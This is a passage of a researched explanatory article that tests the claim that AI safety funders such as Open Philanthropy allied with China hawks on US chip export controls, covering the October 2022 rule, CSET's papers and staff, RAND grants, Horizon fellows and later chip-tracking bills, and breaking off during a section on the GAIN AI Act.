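# Did AI safety funders ally with China hawks on chip export controls?

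## What is the claim, and who has made it?

The claim is that funders who fear AI could wipe out humanity joined forces with China hawks to get the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Much of it holds up. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work, funded a think tank whose researchers called for such restrictions before the government imposed them, and some of those researchers held government posts in the run-up to the first sweeping rule, in October 2022. Open Philanthropy has since funded work specifically on the controls. With its support, the Institute for Security and Technology launched a project in May 2025 to strengthen chip export policy (IST, 2025). There is less evidence that the funders and the hawks planned anything together in 2022, and even less that the rule would not have been issued without the funders.

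### The October 2022 rule

Companies train and run large AI systems on thousands of specialised chips that work in parallel. These chips supply most of the *compute*, or computing power, that an AI developer needs, and very few firms can design or make the best ones. Every advanced chip factory needs American technology, according to *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. This gives the US government a say in who gets the chips.

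The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued a new rule on 7 October 2022. The rule cut China off from the best AI chips, American software for designing them, American machines for making them, and the American parts China would need to build its own chipmaking machines.

BIS required a licence to sell China any chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition singled out chips for data centres, where thousands of them train one model together, and left China free to buy fast chips for games consoles. Officials told sellers to expect a refusal, which made the licence requirement in practice close to a ban. BIS also invoked the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign firms make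 with American technology, so that manufacturers in third countries could not supply the chips instead. The limits on chipmaking machinery began, for processors, at about the 16-nanometre generation. Intel had started mass production at 14 nanometres in 2014, and China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had only just reached that level.

Earlier controls had been narrower. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its top processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, which kept getting them through shell companies. In 2022 officials stopped trying to distinguish military from civilian buyers and applied the chip limits to everyone operating in China. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023) records that BIS justified the rule by citing the use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and the surveillance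 of citizens. Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

### The funders and the hawks

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Its classic example is the mosquito net, which costs little and saves lives, and its followers take choosing a career as seriously as choosing a charity, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022). Careers matter here because the accusation is as much about people who took jobs in Washington as it is about grants. Part of the movement took up longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry most about existential risks,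 which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and many of them rank advanced AI among the greatest of these risks.

Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They are the chief backers of Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, a leading AI company, so some critics suspect a commercial interest behind the philosophical one.

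A China hawk is someone who favours confronting China and limiting its military and technological power. Hawks sit in both parties. The Wire China (2025) reported that they prevailed on chips for most of the period after October 2022, and that both parties in Congress welcomed the controls, with Republicans wanting more. As late as November 2026, Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips* that nearly every US lawmaker opposed selling AI chips to Chinese companies. This broad agreement makes the claim harder to test, because a safety researcher who shares the hawkish view of chips may have allied with the hawks or may just have agreed with them.

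### The Jacobin articles

Jacob Davis set out the accusation at length in *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, published in May 2023 in Jacobin, an American socialist magazine. He argued that public documents showed longtermists had been "key players" in the controls, which other commentators had attributed to protectionism and ordinary hostility to China. Davis regarded the controls as a dangerous escalation.

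Davis cited real documents, some of which support the claim. One was a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. Its members included Jason Matheny, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, a longtermist research centre at Oxford. In September 2020 Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to support multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. Davis also cited papers and Senate testimony by Saif Khan of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money, and a February 2020 brief by Khan's co-author Carrick Flynn. So people with longtermist ties were asking for controls on chip technology well before BIS acted. Khan, one of the keenest, had moved to the White House National Security Council by April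 2021.

Davis then claimed more than his documents support, and part of the problem is his dates. He quoted the commission's advice to stay "at least two generations ahead of China" in microelectronics and attributed it to a 2019 report, three years before the rule. The words come from NSCAI's *Final Report*, which the commissioners approved in March 2021, as Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported. The commission had released an interim report on 4 November 2019, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Congressional Commission Highlights Priorities for Advancing AI* (2019). That report already recommended export controls on chipmaking equipment, as Abdelhady's *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware* (2020) explained, so Davis's chronology is roughly right even though he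 cited the wrong report.

The quotation also doesn't match the rule well. In the final report's executive summary, the line about two generations appears in a passage on funding chip factories in the United States. A separate paragraph covers export controls. There, the commissioners asked for controls on advanced equipment, coordinated with allies, and did not mention stopping the sale of finished AI chips. By September 2022, Sullivan was dismissing a two-generation lead as too small.

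Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Davis linked him to longtermism because his philanthropic venture had ties to longtermists, he had given to a political fund called Future Forward, and he had voiced measured concern about AI safety. These facts don't establish that he is a longtermist, since many people worry about AI for other reasons. Schmidt and Matheny were two of fifteen commissioners, and the executive summary bases its case on military and economic competition with China, without mentioning human extinction. Schmidt seems to fit better with the hawks. If he does belong with them, the commission looks more like an example of the alliance than a longtermist project, since he wanted America to win the technology race and endorsed the same recommendations as Matheny, who had studied existential risk.

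Davis's argument is weakest on what Matheny did in the White House. Matheny held senior posts there on technology and national security, and Davis reasoned that advice on the controls "would have fallen squarely within his professional mandate". But that doesn't establish whether Matheny gave any such advice, what he advised, or whether anyone listened. He also left in June 2022, four months before the rule came out, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He could still have influenced the rule, since officials can shape one long before its publication. Showing that he did would require testimony or records from the drafting, and Davis offered neither.

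Davis also cited Kevin Wolf, a CSET fellow who praised the controls before Congress. Wolf had been the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration from 2010 to 2017. He joined CSET only in February 2022 and testified in February 2023, after the rule was issued. His background in export controls is enough to explain his support for them, without any appeal to longtermism. Davis also thought the rule's language could have come straight out of a CSET paper. But any defence official could have written the passage he quoted, which is about supercomputers that help China design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.

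Davis has varied in how much he claims. In 2023 he wrote that longtermists had exerted "a strong influence" on the rule, then made the weaker claim that, if it was not their direct product, it at least bore "the stamp of their enthusiastic approval". By February 2024 he had dropped the hedge, writing in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. He was again inferring influence from job descriptions, arguing that people from CSET had been "ideally situated to dictate" the controls' contents. A year later he softened the claim slightly, writing in *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (2025) that the controls "seem" to be the work of a "clique" from CSET.

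### Politico's investigation and later versions

People who repeat the claim often cite a better-known investigation, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), but it makes a different claim. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The critics it quoted feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from harms that AI already does, such as bias and misinformation. They also feared that the fellows and their allies would push for a licensing regime that protected OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

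These licences were for building advanced AI, and are separate from the ones BIS requires for exports. Politico's main example was Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, who said in April 2023 that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff.

The investigation does name CSET, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) as recipients of Open Philanthropy grants, and reports that CSET got almost all its funding from that source. But it never mentions export controls or China. Its closest reference to chips is to a Senate committee fellow who worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, the law that subsidises American chip factories. It also counts against Davis's view that Open Philanthropy and Schmidt were part of a single network. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and a critic of Open Philanthropy, described two networks,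 telling Politico that Open Philanthropy's was following "the same playbook" as Schmidt's.

Later writers have reused Politico's quotations in stories about chips. The Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* is largely about Horizon fellows and export controls. It quotes Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objecting that the AI industry is "inserting its staffers into Congress". Stretton said this to Politico two years earlier, about fellows who might help write AI bills.

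From 2025, industry and the right also made the accusation. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, blamed AI "doomers" for proposed limits on its sales to China, and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025). This complaint was the opposite of Jacobin's, and Erwin stated it in the title of *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*.

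On the left, the claim now blames more groups. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia's China Contradiction Versus the National-Security Oligarchy*, described national security leaders and AI "oligarchs" as eager for a merger, with effective altruists no longer at the centre. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) is more cautious. It says that concern about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, was one reason for Biden's chip policy, and that a cluster including Schmidt, CSET and RAND appears to have shaped the administration's thinking. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the publication had little to gain from exaggerating its funder's role.

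### Six parts of the claim

These writers assert different things and often present evidence for one as if it supported another. The claim has six parts that need separate tests.

1. Safety funders paid for relevant work. Grant records can settle this, provided that the recipients worked on chips and did not merely belong to a think tank where someone else did.
2. That work proposed the controls. Here one has to compare what the papers recommended with what BIS did, since a call for limits on chipmaking machines is not yet a call to stop selling AI chips.
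3. Its authors held office. They need to have had a say over the rule while officials were drafting it, and someone who was there needs to confirm that they used it.
4. Existential risk was their motive. A researcher can take Open Philanthropy's money, or even believe that AI may end humanity, and still back the controls for ordinary military reasons.
5. They coordinated with hawks. Meetings, joint campaigns or shared staff would count as evidence, and holding the same opinion would not.
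6. The rule would not have happened without them. This is the hardest part to establish, because it depends on what the Biden administration would have done anyway, with both parties in Congress ready to applaud.

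## How much did people from CSET shape the October 2022 rule?

People from CSET shaped the rule a great deal. Former officials name several CSET alumni among its designers, and one of them, Ben Buchanan, described the work in ChinaTalk's interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, published in January 2026. But the rule went much further than CSET's papers had proposed. The most detailed paper advised against the rule's harshest provision, the near-ban on selling advanced AI chips to China.

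### The grants

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch CSET. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the reasons for the grant, and chip exports are not among them. The funder expected governments to face more and more decisions about AI, and it wanted the people making them to get good advice. It also thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority. It feared accidents and unintended effects such as arms races, and wrote that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse". A funder with that view would be unlikely to start a campaign to keep America as far ahead of China as possible.

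The record supports one part of the accusation, that CSET planned from the start to get people into government. Its stated goals included preparing its staff for "key roles within the policy community". Open Philanthropy also said that it was betting on Matheny and would have to reconsider its support if he left. After he left for the White House in March 2021, Open Philanthropy gave CSET more money.

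Open Philanthropy's records show two further grants to CSET that year, $8 million in January and $38.9 million in August. CSET put the August increase at $42 million and its total funding at more than $100 million. Both grants were for general support, so neither was specifically for chip research. But by August CSET had published its main papers on chip controls, and when it announced the new money it mentioned former staff at the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. Open Philanthropy must have known what kind of work it was renewing. Dewey Murdick, Matheny's successor, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been a risk and that the new one validated the centre's effect on policy.

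CSET maintains that it chooses its own research. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, the agenda comes from questions that policymakers bring and from gaps that its own staff notice, and the centre does not advocate for policies. The claim about advocacy is a little generous, since its papers on chips are full of things the United States "should" do. The claim about choosing topics is harder to fault. Neither Davis nor the Washington Examiner has produced an instruction from Open Philanthropy to work on chips, let alone to reach a particular conclusion. (Nvidia is on CSET's donor list too, for somewhere between $2,500 and $14,999.)

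### What CSET proposed

China can get AI chips by buying them or by making them with imported machines. CSET's researchers wanted to block sales of the machines to China but still allow sales of most chips. China would then depend on foreign suppliers, who could cut off buyers that worried them, such as the army.

Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, singled out lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones. Khan argued that without these machines and related American and Japanese tools, Chinese factories would eventually fall back to the 90-nanometre generation at best, while leading AI chips typically needed 16 nanometres or smaller. China would then have to import its high-end AI chips from the United States and its allies. Khan treated cutting off access as an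 option with real drawbacks, including lost sales for the toolmakers and Chinese retaliation, and left a full assessment to a later paper.

In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) argued that controls on chipmaking equipment should be a high priority, but that AI chips were "not yet a promising target". If Washington blocked the chips while China could still buy the equipment, Flynn argued, Beijing would invest in making its own chips. Something similar had already happened. After the Obama-era controls on Intel's processors, China built its TaihuLight supercomputer around a domestically designed processor, and it was the fastest in the world for two years. Flynn thought controls on chips could work once controls on equipment were in place.

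Later that year, *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan 2020) surveyed the existing rules and showed that the general list of goods needing a licence for China left out graphics processors, the chips developers typically use to train AI. Khan did not call for closing this gap.

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), published in January 2021, the month Biden took office, was the nearest thing to a blueprint for the rule. Khan asked the United States and its allies to refuse licences for advanced chipmaking equipment by default. He offered 16 nanometres as one possible cut-off, which is about where BIS later set the limit for processors, and explained how Washington could use the foreign direct product rule to control chips made abroad. In these respects, his proposals look a lot like the October 2022 rule.

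Khan's proposal looks quite different from the rule on who could buy the chips. He would have refused them to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and anyone collaborating with the military, with exports "broadly permitted for peaceful, commercial uses". He wanted to preserve commercial sales because private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with about $15 billion a year in Chinese state subsidies to the industry, and a broad ban could "severely and irreparably harm" American chipmakers. He wanted officials to use the foreign direct product rule sparingly, when cooperation with allies had failed, and wrote that countries should impose controls together or not at all.

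The clearest trace of AI safety thinking is in a box headed "An AI Governance Proposal", where Khan suggested making sellers report who was buying advanced AI chips. Governments could then cut off developers whose unsafe or unethical work might start "a race to the bottom", as well as those building military systems. Even this control would have targeted only particular developers, based on what they were doing, while the October 2022 rule applied to every buyer in China, however careful.

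NSCAI reached much the same position as Khan. Its final report recommended a policy of refusing licences for equipment "capable of producing chips at the 16nm node and below", as quoted in van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*. For high-end AI chips, *Technology Protection*, a chapter of the NSCAI report, recommended only reporting requirements and controls on particular uses, to prevent human rights violations.

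The rule was toughest on advanced AI chips, where these proposals had been mildest, so it did not simply copy Khan's 2021 paper. Officials applied the foreign direct product rule to those chips for all of China. For equipment, they restricted American tools and tried to persuade the Dutch and the Japanese to follow. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that using the foreign direct product rule on equipment as well would have been more aggressive. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that China's purchases of chipmaking equipment had doubled after the controls took effect.

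### Who went into government

The case for CSET's influence therefore rests more on its people than on its papers, and the evidence about its people is strong. In September 2025, The Wire China published an account of how the rule was made, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymous. It reported that the people who later wrote the policy had instructions to start work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition. Matheny and Khan had joined the administration by April 2021, and Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire had joined by the end of the year.

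Chhabra seems to have had the most influence of the people from CSET. He had written there about restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and several former officials told The Wire China that he became a key architect of the policy. His job was to get the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and the NSC, to agree to it. "Tarun knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in," a former Commerce official said. Former officials quoted in *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* also called his skill and determination central. Chhabra later went to work for Anthropic.

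McGuire, by contrast, spent a decade as a civil servant in the State Department, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He led research at NSCAI before becoming deputy senior director for technology and national security at the NSC. He is relevant to the rule's history, but he is a poor example of Open Philanthropy's funding influencing policy.

Buchanan's own account is the best evidence, because he took part in the process and is proud of the result. He told ChinaTalk that it began in 2021, when a small group arrived at the White House convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. He named Chhabra, McGuire, Khan, Teddy Collins and himself. They believed this largely because of the scaling laws, a finding published in 2020 that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. "Many of us had written about this in 2019 and 2020," he said.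 Getting the government to act took longer. In one meeting, a colleague addressed him as "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory but that they were now dealing with practice.

During 2021 the plan grew from equipment to the AI chips themselves. The Wire China calls this a critical extension but doesn't name the person who proposed it. The scaling laws are an obvious reason for it, but they can't be the whole reason, since Khan's paper appeared about a year after the finding and still favoured selling chips to ordinary companies. Officials' trouble telling military buyers from civilian ones may also have contributed. The larger plan existed by the end of the year. Two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the United States shouldn't use the foreign direct product rule against Russia, as it was planning to do against China.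 Biden approved the China controls by early 2022.

The president had reportedly agreed to the controls by the time Matheny left in June 2022, so Matheny was in office for the key decision. His role in it is still unclear. Buchanan left him out of the small group, though he recalled Matheny asking how many other opportunities like this one were out there. The question suggests that Matheny knew about the plan and liked it, but it doesn't show that he drafted any of it.

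Matheny's best-documented contribution was using his position to recruit Buchanan, another CSET leader, who then worked on the chip controls. Records obtained by the Washington Examiner in April 2026 show that Matheny brought him into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month, so according to these records, Open Philanthropy was not paying for a White House official. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

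The Washington Examiner stretches the story in two places. It stresses that these officials pushed for policies Anthropic supported, and that Moskovitz had invested in the company, but the support it cites is a letter Anthropic sent to the Trump administration in 2025, more than two years after the October 2022 rule. It also reports that Trump rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports". In May 2025 his administration rescinded the AI diffusion rule, a Biden measure from that January that would have required licenses for AI chip sales to most of the world, but it left the October 2022 limits on China in place.

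### Pressure from elsewhere

Other people were also pushing for similar controls, some of them before CSET existed. In 2018 the first Trump administration cut off Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker accused of stealing trade secrets from the American firm Micron. Engineers from the foreign toolmakers left its new $6 billion plant, and the company halted operations the next year, as Khan recounted. American officials had learned, without help from safety funders, that withdrawing equipment could stop a Chinese chip factory.

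Trump's officials tried to restrict exports to Huawei, the telecoms company, in 2019. This went badly at first because suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration responded with the foreign direct product rule, which stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It also blacklisted SMIC, and it had worked with the Dutch government in 2019 to keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, according to CNAS (2025). McGuire told The Wire China that Trump's officials had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off". Khan drew the same conclusion in 2021, citing TSMC's compliance as proof that the method worked. The 2022 rule extended the method from Huawei to China as a whole.

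NSCAI is a weaker example of an influence independent of CSET, because Matheny sat on it and CSET lists it among the bodies that cited CSET's research. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and NSCAI were the two most influential institutions outside government on these policies.

Sullivan had his own reasons to act, and an adviser with other priorities could have ignored the group. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* he said he had believed from the beginning that competition with China was a defining feature of geopolitics and that technology would be central to national security. He created a new NSC directorate for technology and national security and took personal charge of China strategy. Buchanan credits him with giving the group "a lot of rope" while most of the government was busy with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

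The policy was already under way when Sullivan gave a speech on 16 September 2022 setting out his doctrine that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible". Biden had approved it months earlier, and weeks earlier officials had told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The speech explained the controls, though it is often described as their origin. Sullivan also held the policy back. He told ChinaTalk that he had worried about Chinese retaliation and about keeping allies and companies on board, and he defended a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies and none on the rest. Buchanan, who describes his own view as "always maximalist", would have gone further and faster.

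Former officials told The Wire China that Biden wanted the chip controls to be narrow and talked of using a scalpel. But he told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more broadly.

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan on 2 August 2022, and China responded with missile tests and sent close to two hundred military aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone. A former official told The Wire China that the reaction created an "enabling environment" for the controls, though they weren't a direct response to it. The letters to Nvidia went out that month. The crisis probably affected the date of the rule but had little effect on its contents, which officials had been working on for well over a year. They also wanted to act before Chinese companies could get Nvidia's H100, which was about to enter full production.

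### Would the rule have come anyway?

Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment would very likely have come without anyone from CSET. Trump's officials had already begun tightening them, NSCAI had asked for more, and both Sullivan and Biden wanted to compete harder with China. It is less clear that the near-ban on AI chips would have happened without people from CSET.

Few people expected the October 2022 rule. Doug O'Laughlin, president of the consultancy SemiAnalysis, told The Wire China that the end of AI chip sales to China was one of the biggest surprises. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month after the rule, so the White House acted before most politicians had given AI much thought. The Commerce Department was an unlikely source of the idea. Congress had told it in 2018 to identify emerging technologies that needed controls, and NSCAI complained that by early 2021 it had not identified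 any. One person told The Wire China that when officials revised the chip limits in 2023, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits. The White House and three other departments refused. On its own, Commerce would probably have written a milder rule and issued it later.

How much later the rule would otherwise have come is a guess. Some sort of chip rule seems likely in 2023 or 2024, since by then ChatGPT had made AI front-page news and both parties were already hostile to China. But bringing the rule forward was a large effect, because a delay of even a year would have let Chinese companies stock up on H100s, which the officials were trying to prevent.

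In 2025 the second Trump administration closed the NSC's technology directorate, and it later lifted its own ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, in return for 15 percent of the sales. The Wire China reported that some officials blamed the loss of expertise for leaving policy to the president's whim. This is weak evidence of how much the staff mattered, because the president had also changed, and the new one wanted a trade deal with China.

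It is less certain that Open Philanthropy's money got these people their jobs than that they mattered once there. Matheny had already run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Buchanan taught at Georgetown and had published a book on cybersecurity, and McGuire came from the State Department. Biden could have hired all three without CSET. The money most plausibly made a difference in Khan's case. CSET published three of his briefs on chips and export controls between December 2019 and January 2021, and he was at the NSC within about three months of the last one. Without CSET, somebody in the White House might have had to learn the chip supply chain from scratch in 2021, when the H100 was already in development.

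## What have safety funders done on chip controls since 2022, and alongside whom?

Since 2022, safety funders have openly paid for work on enforcing the controls, and researchers they support have often ended up on the same side as China hawks. The most direct link is with Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, whose office hosted a fellow from a safety-funded programme while Banks was campaigning against Nvidia's sales to China. Elsewhere, the two groups mostly seem to have worked separately on the same ideas, with researchers publishing on them and hawks writing bills.

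### RAND under Jason Matheny

Matheny took over RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, in July 2022. Open Philanthropy first gave it money in April 2023, with $5.5 million for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, a page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, explains that Matheny's earlier work, including his time in the White House, had impressed Open Philanthropy. In May, Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $10 million for biosecurity research, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

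A third gift in October 2023, of $10.5 million, went partly to a new research centre on China. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists three later gifts worth $13.5 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025. Including the first two, the gifts total at least $42 million, and Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend the money. The gift descriptions mention emerging technology, security and China rather than chips. But RAND has published research on tracking the location of chips, so some of the money may well have paid for chip work.

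In October 2023 Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", the Washington Examiner reported. He was probably referring to BIS's revision of the chip limits, which came out that month. This is the best evidence that a safety-funded organisation influenced the controls after 2022, but it comes from RAND's own head, who was talking to his staff and had good reason to make their work sound important. "Informed" could mean that RAND suggested a threshold, or only that an official read one of its papers. RAND also has many funders, so the remark doesn't establish that Open Philanthropy paid for those analyses.

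RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that the organisation has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". He was answering a question about AI and biosecurity risks, not chips. Even if his answer is true, the critics' main point could still be right, because Open Philanthropy had no need to influence RAND's findings if it could choose a person whose judgement it already trusted and let him spend the money.

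Matheny also told the meeting that RAND had informed an executive action due the following week, which was President Biden's executive order on AI. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section that required AI developers to report on their training runs and safety tests. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

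Both accounts appear in a letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz demanded to know who at RAND had worked on the order, and accused the organisation of helping the administration censor social media. He put Open Philanthropy's AI-related gifts to RAND in 2023 at $16 million, which matches the total of the April and October gifts.

The executive order governed how companies build AI in the United States, so neither Politico's story nor Cruz's letter is evidence about chip exports. At most they make Matheny's remark more believable, because an organisation that drafted text for one White House policy could have helped with another.

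### Grants for chip work

In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) $240,597 for an "AI Chip Export Control Initiative", according to Open Philanthropy's list of grants. IST said it would investigate why restricted buyers were still getting chips and design a joint enforcement programme for several government agencies. The controls were already more than two years old, so the grant can't have helped to create them, but it shows that the main funder of AI safety work wanted them to succeed.

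Longview Philanthropy advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. In its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025, it expected to award between $2 million and $10 million for technology that checks where AI chips are and what they are doing. It listed better enforcement of American export controls as one use of the technology.

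The main technology on its list was location verification. Servers in known places send signals to a chip and time the replies. A quick reply means the chip must be nearby, and replies to several servers give its rough position. Longview wanted this to work to within about 100 to 500 kilometres, which would usually be enough to tell whether a chip sold to Malaysia had ended up in China. Another idea was a chip that slows down unless someone keeps renewing its licence, so a government could cripple smuggled chips by refusing to renew. Longview also hoped the same devices could help the United States and China verify a treaty against an AI arms race.

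Other grants went to organisations that work on chips among other subjects. Open Philanthropy gave the research group Rethink Priorities $154,801 for AI governance work focused on hardware security features. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank whose research includes compute, got $11.5 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. The grant was for general support, so the amount spent on chip research is unknown.

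Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also funds work on existential risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for him, lists $777,000 in 2025 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank. Tallinn and Moskovitz gave the foundation about $1 million more in 2026. They also gave about $600,000 to TamperSec, a company working on hardware security for AI verification. The grants to the foundation show that safety funders support conservative circles in Washington, where most of the hawks in the chip-control debate work. These grants were also for general support, and they don't establish that anyone paid the foundation to take a position on chips.

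### Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in government, got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the executive branch. Three of Horizon's placements relate to chips.

One Horizon fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees them in the House. Another studied at BIS whether export controls could reduce risks where AI and biology meet. Both received offers to stay on in government. These details come from Horizon's own profiles of its fellows, so there is little doubt about them.

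The third placement, in Banks's office, matters more politically. While the fellow was there, staff for Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, wrote letters raising concerns about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of foreign ones. The Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, and got no reply. The fellow had an opportunity for influence, but there is no evidence of how they used it.

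Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico it doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Politico found a 2022 document, last updated by Open Philanthropy, saying the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said ideological diversity was welcome and candidates needn't hold any particular worldview. Someone close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of both effective altruism and export controls.

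I expect a fellow who understands chips to have some effect in an office where few people do, though a senator who already wants to confront China doesn't need a fellow to suggest it.

### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explained that the rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes stayed cut off. The remaining countries could each buy up to a cap, normally equal to 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips from 2025 to 2027, with higher limits for trusted companies and for governments that made a deal with the United States.

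The rule also restricted where companies could store the most powerful models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it. Longview, a safety funder, cited such requirements in a request for proposals as a reason to develop devices that limit how fast data can leave a computer. It was ready to pay for this technology, which would help companies comply.

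There is little evidence here of an alliance with hawks. The Carnegie paper called the rule badly flawed but favored keeping its basic structure. Nvidia and Oracle fought the rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced its repeal, days before companies had to comply. According to CSET, BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The October 2022 rule stayed in force, as did later controls on countries that might pass chips to China.

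### Tom Cotton and chip tracking

The same month, Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act. It would require advanced AI chips to be equipped with some form of location verification before export, and sellers to report signs of tampering or diversion. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the bill as bipartisan, and Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, planned a similar one in the House.

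The work of safety-funded researchers matches a China hawk's bill most closely on location verification. CSET noted that research from RAND, CNAS and IAPS had found such verification possible, though limited. All three had received funding from Open Philanthropy. Longview was also inviting people to build a working version, with a deadline a few weeks after Cotton introduced the bill.

This still doesn't show that they planned it together. CSET doesn't say that Cotton consulted any of these researchers. Chip smuggling was a well-known problem, and checking where the chips are is an obvious response. Even Nvidia had indicated that software might be able to do this. The funders seem to have paid for some of the technical groundwork, which made a hawk's proposal easier to defend, whether or not anyone arranged it.

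### The GAIN AI Act and Nvidia's "doomers"

Banks's GAIN AI Act got further, into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Banks promoted it as an "America First amendment" on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

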